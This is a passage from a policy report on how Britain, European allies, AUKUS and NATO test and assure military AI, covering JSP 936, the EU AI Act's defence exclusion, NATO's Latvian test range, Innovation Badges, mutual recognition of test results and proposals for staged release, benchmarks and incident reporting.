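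In the same month, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, based on a Freedom of Information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. This doesn't necessarily break the rules. JSP 936 makes users responsible for checking the output of low-risk office tools, and it requires no central register of documents. But it does require staff to label products made with AI that falls within its scope. Without a record, the ministry will find it hard to know how often they do, and a policy paper containing an invented fact could pass through several offices before anyone checks its source.

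CSIS found two gaps that matter more for weapons. First, the ministry has not yet turned JSP 936's duties to monitor and reassess AI into concrete contract terms. Its standard contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but were not written for training data or model weights (the numbers that a model learns). The ministry can therefore have a duty to retest a model without a contractual right to what it needs for the test. Second, the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's central AI body, has not published the minimum evidence needed for each of the five risk levels, which CSIS recommends it do. Until it does, two teams with equally risky systems can reasonably disagree about how much testing is enough.

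Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed JSP 936 and identified eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Hiring outside testers won't quickly solve these difficulties, because both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them are limited, as techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) explains. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook this year that turns JSP 936 into practical guidance, according to Burges Salmon.

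Britain's most promising step is the AI Model Arena, a platform on which suppliers run their models against the same military tasks. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. A September notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, shows that the centre is using it for a competition on AI-enabled swarms. The arena lets officials compare models side by side, a comparison NATO did not have when it bought Maven from a single supplier.

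The Arena mainly helps to choose a model, though. The Defence AI Centre says that more comprehensive tests will follow before deployment, but also that the tool will ultimately provide the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. The second claim is doubtful for any system whose errors depend on its users, its radio link or the weather. CSIS adds that the Arena has no permanent funding arrangements and no set process for feeding its results into monitoring after a system enters service.

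### France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland

Other European allies have published less about how they check AI, but have said a good deal about control of weapons. In a joint paper for UN talks in 2022, France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other European countries proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

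The word "completely" makes the ban narrow. A munition whose commander sets limits before launch is under some control, so it would probably fall under regulation rather than the ban. The strictness of the regulation then matters, and for that each country needs national rules on testing.

In the table, "not established" means it is unclear whether a public rule exists. A ministry may have an internal rule or may have revised its policy since the dates given.

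| Country | Adoption goal | Testing duty for AI | Who checks | Wording on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Three-month contracts for software and AI; a digital targeting web by 2027 | Compulsory from planning to service under JSP 936, with targets that each team sets | Approvers who depend on the risk rating; an annual statement from each organisation | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
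| France | Lead Europe in military AI (2024) | AI-specific error limits: not established | The defence procurement agency (DGA) tests weapons; a defence ethics committee advises | "Sufficient" human control and lasting command responsibility (2019) |
| Germany | A single target for all forces: not established | AI-specific error limits: not established | The procurement office's technical centres test equipment | Rejects lethal autonomous weapons wholly outside human control (2021) |
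| Netherlands | Wider use of data science and AI under a strategy for 2023 to 2027 | AI-specific error limits: not established | A ministry committee reviews the legality of new weapons; a checker for AI accuracy: not established | "Meaningful human control" |
| Poland | Bring AI into the forces under a strategy that runs to 2039 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

France has moved furthest of the four in building an organisation for defence AI. In 2024 it created a ministerial agency, AMIAD, to develop the technology with its own engineers and computing power. A ministry that builds its own models can inspect their weights and training data, which the British contract conditions were not designed to secure. But AMIAD is not an independent judge of the AI it builds, so France still needs testers outside the agency.

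The French defence ministry's ethics committee accepted in 2021 that lethal weapons could include some autonomous functions under human control, but it opposed fully autonomous weapons that could change their own rules of operation. This distinction in French policy gives designers more guidance than the word "sufficient" alone, but it doesn't give testers a limit on how many wrong targets are acceptable.

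German and Dutch forces have long-standing arrangements for testing equipment or reviewing the legality of weapons. These can catch a munition that explodes too early or a weapon that is unlawful by design, but they will catch a detector that fails on one kind of snow-covered vehicle only if somebody asks for that test. The Dutch government has perhaps been more active abroad than any of the others. It hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, though a summit declaration is much weaker evidence than a test report.

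Poland has more reason than the others to adopt military AI quickly, since it borders Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. That makes the blanks in its row more worrying. But a frontline state also has more reason to keep its testing rules secret, so the blanks are poor evidence that Poland doesn't test.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but it does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or armed forces use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU justifies this exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is more suitable for regulating lethal force. EU law therefore does not impose requirements on targeting systems like those for high-risk civilian systems, which include risk management, logging, human oversight and suitable accuracy.

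The exclusion depends on purpose, so the same software can fall on either side of it:

- A company sells navigation software only to armies. The Act does not apply.
- It sells the same product to armies and fire brigades. The Act applies to the product, and the company must comply with whatever rules fit its civilian use.
- An army buys a civilian image recogniser and uses it to find tanks. The Act does not cover that military use.
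- An army lends a military recogniser to the police to look for a missing child. The system comes under the Act for that purpose, and whoever puts it to that use has to make sure it complies.

Dual-use products may therefore reach a ministry with useful paperwork about their data and known limits. But the evidence comes from civilian conditions, and tests for a fire brigade, for example, don't show how a product performs against an enemy using camouflage nets. A company could also avoid the Act by selling a separate military version, and the ministry might then receive less documentation for the more dangerous product.

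Unlike NATO's principles, the EU's funding condition on autonomous weapons has an immediate consequence, because a project that breaks it doesn't get the money. The regulation behind the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, denies support to lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. The European Commission screens proposals for ethical problems before it awards a grant.

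But the fund's rules don't define meaningful human control, and they require only that it be possible. A consortium could develop a munition with an approval button that an army later switches off. The rule also allows defensive countermeasures, and it doesn't apply to weapons that governments develop with their own money.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025. According to CSIS, the agency noted that military AI needs updates too often for a full qualification cycle each time, and that new approaches should formalise the trade-off between safety and operational tempo. The agency is right that armies need a shorter route for small updates, as the launcher detector's repeated retests showed, but it can only advise. A government has to decide how much safety to give up for speed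 and record who made the decision.

### What AUKUS has tried out

The three AUKUS members have run AI together in the field. The House of Commons Defence Committee reports that British, Australian and American vehicles and drones formed a "collaborative swarm" in a trial the MOD publicised in May 2023. The ministry said at the time that the partners had exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight. In a 2024 exercise, autonomous drones from the three countries worked together to identify targets, reportedly the first use of such systems by Britain and its allies in a real-time military setting.

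These trials are good evidence that the three countries can connect their machines and run each other's models, but weak evidence that the systems are reliable. The committee's account of them includes no error rates, pass marks or comparison with people doing the same task. It also omits how well the systems coped with jamming or deception, which an enemy would try first.

Retraining a drone's model in flight is technically impressive, but it makes assurance harder. Under JSP 936, British testers must check old as well as new behaviour after an update. A drone retrained to recognise a new vehicle may become worse at recognising ambulances, and nobody can run 299 trials before it reaches the target area. A force could allow retraining in flight for a surveillance drone whose pictures an analyst checks later. For an armed drone, the force would need automatic tests on stored pictures and a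 rule that the old model stays in control until the new one passes.

The partners have also started on shared technical foundations. A British general told the committee about an AI framework for the P-8, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three countries fly, with common standards for data and cloud computing. In August 2024 the three countries loosened export controls on some defence products traded between them, which should make it easier to exchange software for testing. But members of techUK complained that Britain's AUKUS work on AI had no "centre of gravity". The three countries were already flying together, yet the MPs were still recommending talks on common approaches to the ethical use of autonomy and to labelling data, which includes the images used to train drones.

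### Which gaps recur

Almost none of these policies set a pass mark for military AI systems. Britain comes closest, because JSP 936 requires each team to set a target, while the American directive makes an official responsible for minimum thresholds. Neither country has published figures for a type of system that another ally could compare with its own.

Independent checking is the next most common weakness. Britain sends its riskiest projects to senior people, but the projects make the initial risk rating themselves, and Britain recommends but does not require an independent ethics check for large or risky projects. France and Germany have official equipment testers, who may be a better starting point than Britain's RAISOs if they get AI specialists and the authority to fail a system.

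Britain has gone further than the others in two areas. It says publicly that a system that behaves badly must be withdrawn, and it requires its own officials to examine foreign AI. The EU has closed a smaller gap by making human control a condition of its grants.

All of these are policies, and there is much less public evidence that governments apply them. That evidence consists of 17 British appointments and a first round of self-written statements, a testing platform used for at least one competition, and AUKUS trials that showed the machines could work together. A ministry could publish how many AI systems it has retested or withdrawn without revealing any system's weaknesses to an enemy. Britain chose to leave such counts out of its first report, when it may have had few systems to count. That choice will be harder to justify as contracts from the three-month lane turn into systems in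 service.

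## Whether one ally's tests can serve another

Britain requires its own officials to check foreign AI before its forces use it. If every ally did the same, they would repeat much of the work. If ten NATO members bought the launcher detector described earlier and each ran the full 1,794 trials at 20 a day, they would need 897 days of range time in total. If nine of them accepted the tenth's results, the total would fall to 90 days, and each of the nine could field the detector about three months sooner.

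Mutual recognition means accepting another ally's test results or certificates without repeating the tests. NATO hopes to encourage it with Innovation Badges, a quality mark for products that have been through its tests. A ministry could then buy a badged product without running its own national evaluation, according to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge*. Sharing results could also improve the evidence. For example, Norway could run trials in snow and Greece could run them in dry hills, and each would learn more than it could alone.

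### What the second ally has to know

A test result is useful to another country only if it comes with enough detail to show what the testers did. For the launcher detector, the second ally would need to know:

- The software version. A result for version 4.1 is weak evidence about version 4.3 if the developer retrained the model in between.
- The data. If some pictures were in both the training set and the test set, a high score may show only that the detector remembered them.
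- The operating conditions. Trials in a Latvian forest in May reveal little about a Norwegian coast in January.
- The thresholds. One is the pass mark. The other is how confident the software must be before it marks an object, and an army that raises this setting to reduce false alarms will also miss more launchers.
- The configuration. The same model may do worse with a cheaper camera or a smaller processor.
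- The operators' training. Analysts with six months' practice will probably catch more of the detector's errors than analysts with two days' practice.

All this would fit on a few pages. The difficulty is getting the first ally and its supplier to disclose it.

### Test centres, ranges and Task Force X

In the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, NATO's members chose several ways to produce evidence that others could use. The earliest tests can take place in the test centres of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups, which also signs contracts on members' behalf. DIANA arranged for Britain to try out software from MyLanguage, a Californian company, that translates speech offline in 23 languages for military medics. According to NATO DIANA (2025), a member can buy a prototype without a further competition once it has succeeded in a demonstration. Tests would still be needed, because a demonstration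 in one pair of languages wouldn't show that the software translates a patient's drug allergy correctly in another.

Innovation Ranges are permanent sites for testing products in realistic conditions. NATO lists five pilot ranges: drones in Latvia, cyber security in Estonia, communications in Finland and Sweden, underwater systems in Italy and shallow-water systems in the Netherlands. None specialises in AI, although an event in Finland in December 2025 included AI for decision support, according to the Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges*.

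Task Force X adds new products to deployed units, so it can supply evidence from conditions closest to real use. In July 2026, NATO called the first Task Force X, in the Baltic, successful but did not say how it had measured success.

The commitment to mutual recognition is weak. In the plan, NATO members agreed only to "endeavour", on a voluntary basis, to accelerate "cross-recognition of certification standards". A ministry that accepts another country's standard as sound can still repeat the test of a particular product. NATO has also not published its own certification standard for AI, so there is little to recognise yet.

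### The counter-drone trials in Latvia

Latvia's range, at the Sēlija training area, is the furthest ahead. It opened in February 2026, with five test campaigns planned for the year. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, took part in March, and NATO expected another 18 in May, according to Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations to pick and* (2026).

NATO designed the tests with other buyers in mind. It worked with Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia to adapt a European civilian standard for testing counter-drone systems. UK Defence Journal reported that NATO also expects observers from the other ranges to attend, so that all the ranges use the same method. NATO wants to keep changing the method as the technology changes, so a score from March may not be comparable with one from November.

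In mitk.am's *Լատվիայի սոճու անտառներում ձևավորվում է ՆԱՏՕ-ի անօդաչու թռչող սարքերի ապագան* (2026), the founder of the German company RDC Systems described an earlier campaign in which Ukrainian operators assessed rival systems side by side. NATO then gave the companies detailed evaluations. RDC had struggled to prove its drone's speed in public, but NATO's radars confirmed it. Another ally can rely on such a measurement much more than on a company's marketing.

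Major Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian centre that runs the range, said the tests had also revealed a significant gap between what European electronic warfare companies make and what a modern battlefield requires, according to UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*.

Public demonstrations at the range are much weaker evidence. In late May a Swedish interceptor made three simulated attacks on a target drone and hit on the first and third. Two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. A Latvian interceptor brought down its target after an earlier attempt had failed, but its maker's chief executive wasn't sure whether it had done so autonomously or in manual mode. "I was so stressed that I didn't see the result," he said in Defense News' *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s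 counter-drone* (2026). The range may well have recorded the mode, but without that record another ally couldn't tell whether to credit the hit to the software or the pilot.

### What an Innovation Badge certifies

NATO has raised the planned requirements for its badge. In June 2025 it planned to give badges to companies that showed their products to the military, Euronews (2025) reported. According to DSEI Gateway News' *NATO ratify new rapid acquisition plan summit*, a NATO official said the badges would show buyers that NATO had used the technology. By May 2026 NATO planned to use the badge as a quality mark for systems that a range had tested under agreed procedures, with a score from one to ten for each use case, such as protecting a border or a convoy.

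A senior official told UK Defence Journal that the badge is an assurance from a trusted party that the system performs as described, "not a certification". He compared it to Common Criteria, a framework under which many countries accept each other's security evaluations of computer products. The comparison works less well for AI. An encryption device that passes in Canada should work the same way in Portugal, but the mine detectors described earlier did much worse on American photographs than on Italian ones.

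Members were due to agree on the rules over the summer of 2026, and NATO was to award the first badges in September. It does not appear to have announced any by early December. It may have awarded some quietly, or members may still be negotiating.

NATO nevertheless opened its counter-drone marketplace on 5 November (NATO, 2026). Members can order 16 systems from five companies without a new tender. In May, Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, had said NATO aimed to run standardised tests on the chosen systems in September to give buyers "reasonable assurance" of their performance. In July, NATO had said the marketplace would offer tested systems.

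It is unclear whether those tests took place. The assessment drew on experience from NATO and national trials and exercises, and all the systems were already in use in allied countries and Ukraine, according to Anews' *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (2026). NATO set aside €3.1 million for members and its own commands to test the systems further, or about €194,000 per system if the money is split evenly.

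*Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) describes the four scenarios to which NATO matched the products. One is a 20-kilometre stretch of border, and another is a convoy up to 300 metres long moving at up to 50 km/h. These figures define the task, but not how many drones a system must stop. The US Army's counter-drone marketplace gives buyers performance data from real-world tests, according to Air University's *Counter-UAS marketplace streamlines acquisition, first purchases total $13 million*. Chomsky's *U.S. Army signs counter-UAS letter of intent with NATO allies to expand* reports that the Army signed a letter of intent in June to expand the marketplace to allies. Test data helps a foreign buyer more than a score out of ten does, if it is detailed enough for the buyer to find trials on terrain like its own.

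A badge may reveal little about a product's AI. In the 2025 plan, members said products would earn badges by demonstrating their "level of maturity and readiness". A mature product is past the prototype stage, but its AI model can still fail in fog. The newer badge is better because the range tests the whole system, including its AI. But a product could score eight with a good image recogniser, or with a mediocre one and an excellent radar that makes up for it.

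The score also depends on which aircraft the testers fly. If all of them represent hostile drones, a system that attacks anything airborne will get a perfect score, and the test will not show how often it would attack a friendly drone or an air ambulance.

A badge covers only the configuration tested. Companies will have to retest after significant changes but perhaps not after minor ones, and in May members had not agreed which changes counted as significant. Palestini said that drone tactics in Ukraine had changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025, while NATO wants a test campaign about every six weeks. A company that updated its software with each change of tactics would produce two or three versions between campaigns. UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter-drone problem* warned that the system in the field in December might be meaningfully different from the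 one that earned the badge in September.

### Joining three allies' tools

Complete evidence about each product would still leave a gap, because allies plan to connect their products. Suppose one ally's detector is right 95% of the time. It feeds another ally's data-fusion tool, which combines reports from several sensors and is right 97% of the time. A third ally's recommender, which proposes a response, is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and every step must be right, the whole chain is right with probability

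0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.875

or about 88% of the time. Each tool would meet a pass mark of 95%, but the chain is wrong about one time in eight.

Errors are seldom independent, since the fog that hides a vehicle from the detector may also cause errors in the fusion tool. The chain would be right 87% of the time if the three tools never made errors in the same cases, and 95% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Correlated errors therefore raise the chain's average accuracy but concentrate its failures in certain conditions. A chain that is right 95% of the time overall could be wrong every time there is fog, and an enemy could delay acting until there is fog.

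Correlated errors do more harm when allies use one tool to check another. If two detectors learned from the same pictures and make the same mistakes, the second adds almost nothing. This is a practical concern in NATO's marketplace. Alta Ares won six of the 16 lots, and the interceptors it offers run on its own AI software, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Franco-Ukrainian Alta Ares wins 6 of 16 NATO counter-drone system lots*. If neighbouring allies buy two of the company's systems to back each other up, both may miss the same targets.

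These calculations also assume that each tool works as well with foreign partners as it did in its own test. The fusion tool's 97% may come from tests on reports from its own country's detectors. If foreign reports use different labels and the tool is right only 85% of the time on those, the chain's accuracy falls to about 77%, even if the tools' errors are independent. Joining tools can also raise accuracy, for instance when radar data lets the fusion tool correct the detector's mistake. Nobody can tell from three separate test reports which will happen, so the joined system needs its own test.

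This limits how much testing allies can avoid through mutual recognition. If a coalition has three detectors, three fusion tools and three recommenders, its members can share tests of the nine products, but they could combine those products into 27 different chains. If each supplier releases four updates a year, any one chain changes 12 times a year.

NATO has begun trying out linked systems. In August 2026, the exercise Baltic Trust brought 650 people from 24 countries to Latvia to connect sensors, jammers and command systems. They used SAPIENT, a British protocol on its way to becoming a NATO standard, which had linked more than 70 systems in earlier trials, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*. A common protocol lets a command system read a foreign radar's reports, but it doesn't prevent the radar from mistaking a goose for a drone.

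In October a two-week NATO experiment in Latvia focused on whether equipment could work as a single system. According to bb.lv's *Дроны-перехватчики уже дежурят на границе Латвии* (2026), participants demonstrated the whole sequence, from detecting a drone to intercepting it and analysing the information with AI. Some interceptor drones already guard the Latvian border. The commander of Latvia's armed forces, Kaspars Pudāns, said he would never claim that they could shoot down every drone.

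### Why allies can't simply exchange test reports

The list of failures is the most useful part of a test report, but it is also the part that would most interest an enemy. A country may therefore share a test score but keep the test images secret, so its ally can't check whether any of them showed snow.

Major General Lynch, the NATO intelligence official quoted earlier, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) that intelligence shared among allies has to cross 32 national classification systems. ClearanceJobs reported that he wants sharing to become the default, whereas current systems treat it as an exception. Major General Rainer Beeck, NATO's cyberspace commander, said in November that someone has to classify each kind of data and that "the problem is the trust", according to The News International.

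In the 2025 plan, members agreed to consider unclassified test sites so that start-ups could take part. Results from these sites should be easier to share, but testers there can't use classified images or jamming techniques.

National limits on use cause a different problem, because a test covers a system only as the testing country uses it. The Blaze interceptor, which Latvia is giving to its border teams, finds and follows a target by itself, but an operator decides whether to set off the warhead. A trial of Blaze therefore measures the drone and the operator together. A country that let the drone set off its own warhead would need new evidence. So would a country that required a second officer to approve each attack, because the target might be gone before approval arrived.

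Allies also document their models differently. In May 2026 Lynch outlined a hypothetical case in which two NATO members have each trained a model on national imagery, using their own labelling conventions, and send a NATO commander contradictory intelligence reports. For example, one model might be 90% confident that a site holds rocket launchers, and the other 80% confident that it holds only lorries. The commander can't simply choose the higher number, because the first country may label any lorry with tubes on its back as a launcher, or its model may be overconfident. Lynch called for agreed standards on how countries train and document models, how they attribute AI-enabled products, and what level of confidence is good enough for a given use.

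The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) warns that conflicting standards could fragment the transatlantic market for defence technology if governments codify them. It argues that allies need at least a baseline standard for specific military uses of AI.

A supplier may also change a model after the test. If a ministry runs the model on its own computers, it can check for changes in seconds by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one in the test report. It can't do this if the model runs on the supplier's servers, so it has to rely on the contract and the supplier's honesty.

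### The dispute over common software

Allies could avoid many of these problems by all using the same software, because they could share one set of documents and test one chain instead of 27. Military Times reported that Lynch wanted one common AI model and interface for national and commercial partners. But Breaking Defense quoted him at the same conference asking for common documentation for AI models and common interfaces, a narrower request that would leave countries free to keep their own models.

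ECFR agrees that NATO needs an integrated system but warns that whoever defines its standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. The US Air Force manages updates to the Government Reference Architecture, the American drone software described earlier, and its distribution. Parts of the software also fall under American arms export rules, which could restrict sales of European drones that use it.

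ECFR's best example is the Storm Shadow missile. Britain and France gave it to Ukraine, but Ukraine initially couldn't fire it at targets inside Russia because the missile's mission-planning software and data needed American approval. This example concerns permission, but dependence on an ally can also weaken assurance of reliability, because a government that isn't allowed to change its software can't fix a fault that its own tests reveal.

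ECFR wants all participating governments to see the source code, and an independent multinational authority to certify, manage and distribute the software. Its model is the Linux Foundation, which looks after the core of the Linux operating system while many companies adapt it. This arrangement would help allies verify what ordinary software does, but it would help less with neural networks. Even an expert with full access can't read a network's error rate from its code, so allies would still have to test it.

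The GLOBSEC US Foundation sees Europe's dependence on American cloud services, computing power and software as a strategic concern, but considers "unmanaged decoupling" the main risk. NATO wants its members' forces to work together, while the EU wants control over critical technologies. Without coordination, the two could end up with defence AI that is incompatible in a crisis. Ministries in the 23 countries that belong to both organisations might also have to test the same product against two standards.

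Supporters of a common platform reply that it can be open. Colonel David, who directs NATO's Maven team, called its version of Maven "an open and extensible platform" built for fast integration, according to NATO DIANA. Maven can run French models as well as American ones, so allies could share it without all relying on one model. This does less to address the fear of dependence, because every model would still run on an American company's platform. ECFR concedes that no ally outside Ukraine has integrated its forces digitally on the American scale and that a parallel European system would be expensive. Forces that waited for one could spend years with systems that barely connect.

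There is also a technical argument against sharing a single model. If two allies' models answer yes or no and are each independently right 95% of the time, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases. Lynch worries about how a commander should handle such conflicts, but each conflict also shows that one of the models is wrong. If both allies use the same model on the same pictures, their reports will never conflict. In 5% of cases both will be wrong, and their agreement will make the error look confirmed.

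NATO is working on a common architecture that would connect national systems without requiring every member to use the same equipment, according to IBTimes UK. Commanders could still check one system's output against another's, but someone would have to test the combinations of systems.

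## Proposals for adopting quickly without weakening assurance

Testing every combination of allied systems before use would take years. Officials and researchers have therefore proposed ways for forces to start using AI sooner and still find out how reliable it is. A ministry could combine most of these proposals, but armed forces have published very little evidence of how well they work.

### Matching the tests to the possible harm

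The easiest way to save time is to test harmless uses lightly. In *Pathways to Action*, the text of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), participating states recommended making tests "proportionate to intended benefits and risks" and limiting each system to the uses it has been tested for. A civilian pilot project in Singapore led to a similar view. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), people tolerate fewer errors from a clinical tool than from a customer service chatbot.

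Officials would describe the use, work out the worst plausible harm and how soon someone would notice it, and choose the tests and the approver accordingly. This requires little beyond staff time. The main objection, which also applies to Britain's risk ratings, is that project teams usually rate their own systems and have a strong incentive to choose a low rating. Rating each system by the harm it could do if its safeguards failed would make underrating harder, but it would also send more safe projects to busy senior officials.

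Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, also proposes grading individual decisions by the software's confidence in identifying a target. Troops could act at once on high confidence, but medium confidence would require human review and low confidence would require more intelligence. Common thresholds would fix an inconsistency between NATO members. NATO officials at the Sigonella air station in Italy have acknowledged that members apply different ones.

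A confidence score is only the software's own estimate, and it can be too high. Suppose a detector reports at least 95% confidence for each of 1,000 objects but, because of fog, identifies only 850 correctly. If high-confidence identifications skip review, troops would act on 150 wrong ones. A force would first have to check how often high-confidence identifications are correct in each operating condition, and require review in any condition where it hadn't done so.

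### Widening the release in steps

In a staged release, a small group first uses the system for a limited task, and the system's owner adds users and tasks as the evidence improves. REAIM's participants recommended a "structured training and familiarisation phase" before operational use. Exercises can serve as a middle stage. Kreps reports that allied forces used ConductorOS, a decision-support tool that combines sensor data, during the Talisman Sabre 2025 exercise. She warns that exercise results may overstate a system's readiness if the exercise lacks the stress of facing a real enemy.

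NATO rolled out Maven to one headquarters after another, but it did not publish the accuracy the system had to reach before each expansion. A staged rollout does little for assurance unless a poor result can stop the next stage.

Staged release duplicates some work, because staff have to keep the old method running for comparison. It can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, an officer might paste a draft order into a tool approved for memos and find that it works well, and a month later the whole office might be doing the same. Technical limits on what data the tool accepts protect against this better than a written instruction does.

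### Testing that continues in service

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon build benchmarks from military tasks and require suppliers to test their products on them before it awards a contract. The Pentagon's own specialists would try to make the models fail, and testers would repeat the benchmarks after the models entered service. A central repository would hold the scores so officials could compare each version of a model with the last.

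The proposal would double the $10 million budget for testing and research. The increase is a small fraction of what the Pentagon expected to save by cutting its test office. Experts have not agreed on how often to retest.

Benchmarks become less useful, however, as developers learn what scores well, so testers have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. Automated scoring makes repeated tests affordable. A language model often does the scoring, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Someone then has to check that model's scoring too.

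The Pentagon began a benchmarking pilot with Scale AI in February 2024, but the Federation's memo reports no results from it. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) gives better evidence that specialised benchmarks can find faults that a general score would miss. It describes a benchmark on foreign policy decisions, built by Scale AI with CSIS, in which language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. A British planner who didn't know this could mistake a bias in the software for military advice. Callahan works for Scale AI, which has an interest in selling such tests, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

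### Evaluators who can stop a release

Someone also needs the power to act on a bad score, and the most demanding proposal would give it to evaluators outside the project. Officials would set a threshold beforehand, and the evaluators would test the exact version that troops will use. If it fell short, the project could not field it unless a senior official overruled the evaluators in writing and for a limited time, an exception that would be essential in wartime.

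The strongest objection to giving evaluators a veto is that they will tend to be too cautious, because people blame them for the failures they let through and seldom for the delays they cause. A deadline would help. If the evaluators had not decided within, say, 30 days, the senior official would decide on the evidence available.

Civilian experience provides only partial support. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI website, reports that 11 jurisdictions have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies to test general-purpose models. It also describes a voluntary framework for government tests of advanced models, which President Trump established in June 2026. These bodies show that governments can build teams of skilled testers, but not how military commanders would respond if testers told them to delay using a system.

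### Incident reports and contract terms

Some faults will get through any test. REAIM's participants recommended keeping audit trails and setting up ways to report incidents. Kreps would attach the time, model version, thresholds and supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation, so investigators could reconstruct a decision. A unit would then report each serious error, including those a reviewer caught in time, and a central team would warn everyone using the same version.

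Allies can find rare faults much sooner by pooling their experience. If a fault appears about once every 100 days in each of ten forces, one force alone will wait about 100 days on average to see it, but the ten together will see it after about 10 days.

But a collection of incident reports also reveals weaknesses, and soldiers may hide mistakes if they expect punishment. An alliance could circulate the warning and the software version without the images, and protect people who promptly report an honest error. Reporting would probably work better for near misses than for disasters, because the pressure for secrecy is strong once people have died, as the Pentagon's decision to hold back its report on Minab shows.

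Evaluators and investigators can do little if the supplier controls everything they need. Contracts should therefore give the buyer the right to test the exact version it will use, notice before any change, a way to restore the old version, and access to the logs. Trump's June memorandum requires American agencies to secure notice and approval of material changes, while Britain's standard contract conditions were not written for AI models. Suppliers will charge for these rights, and some may refuse to sell.

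Governments with arms industries also resist disclosure. At the UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. But a buyer can measure a model's error rate without either, by running the model on the buyer's own data. Test access is therefore a much smaller demand than the open source code that ECFR wants for shared drone software. A small ministry may still lack the bargaining power to get test access, which is a good reason for several allies to buy together.

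### Does assurance speed up adoption?

Supporters of these measures often argue that they add no time overall, because commanders use systems they trust. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that rapid development makes work on responsible use more urgent and that "the two go hand-in-hand", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Callahan argues that military leaders' confidence in AI must come from rigorous, continuous testing.

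Some evidence suggests that people underuse good technology when they distrust it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, expert test pilots in Air Combat Evolution, an American research programme on AI for air combat, often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. This doesn't show that a test report would have changed their minds, and a few more weeks of flying with the system might have done more.

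People also readily adopt tools that nobody has assured. Commanders may well use what they trust, but they often trust a tool because it is familiar. Kreps writes that Ukrainian soldiers used WhatsApp and Telegram to coordinate attacks because the apps were convenient. By September 2024 the Ukrainian government had banned Telegram on official devices, fearing that Russia could use it to track troops and direct missiles. At Central Command, some staff reportedly trusted Maven to catch stale intelligence, which it apparently did not do.

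Both sides have few measured cases. According to Kreps, early laser-guided bombs were technically viable in Vietnam well before they were widely used. She attributes the delay to long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is the clearest historical example of the harm done by skipping tests. The Navy had barely tested it with live warheads before the Second World War, partly to save money. In combat it ran about three metres too deep and its detonators often failed. The Navy did not correct the faults until the autumn of 1943, almost two years into its war, partly because officials at first blamed the crews.

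Realistic tests with a crew might expose problems that better software tests would miss. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed, but that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

Testing speeds up adoption only when it prevents more delay than it causes. If a test takes three months and would catch a fault that would otherwise force an army to withdraw the system for a year, it saves time on average only if the chance of such a fault is above 25%. That is plausible for a target recogniser on new terrain but not for a translation tool that thousands of people already use. For most office software, assurance will probably slow adoption a little. For a weapon, the main reason to test is to avoid killing the wrong people, so the test would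 be worth three months even if it saved no time.

### A planning assistant, from the office to operations

The example below, a language model that helps a headquarters write supply plans, shows how the proposals could fit together. The stages and numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence that opens it | Who decides | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified staff work | On 100 past tasks, it makes no more serious errors than staff did; users have had training; the contract guarantees notice of changes | The head of the staff branch | Someone enters classified data; the supplier changes the model without notice; checkers find invented facts in more than 2% of sampled drafts |
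| Exercises | Four months of corrected drafts show that users find its errors; it passes a benchmark that the supplier has not seen | The exercise director, if independent evaluators agree | Officers using it let through clearly more serious errors than officers working without it |
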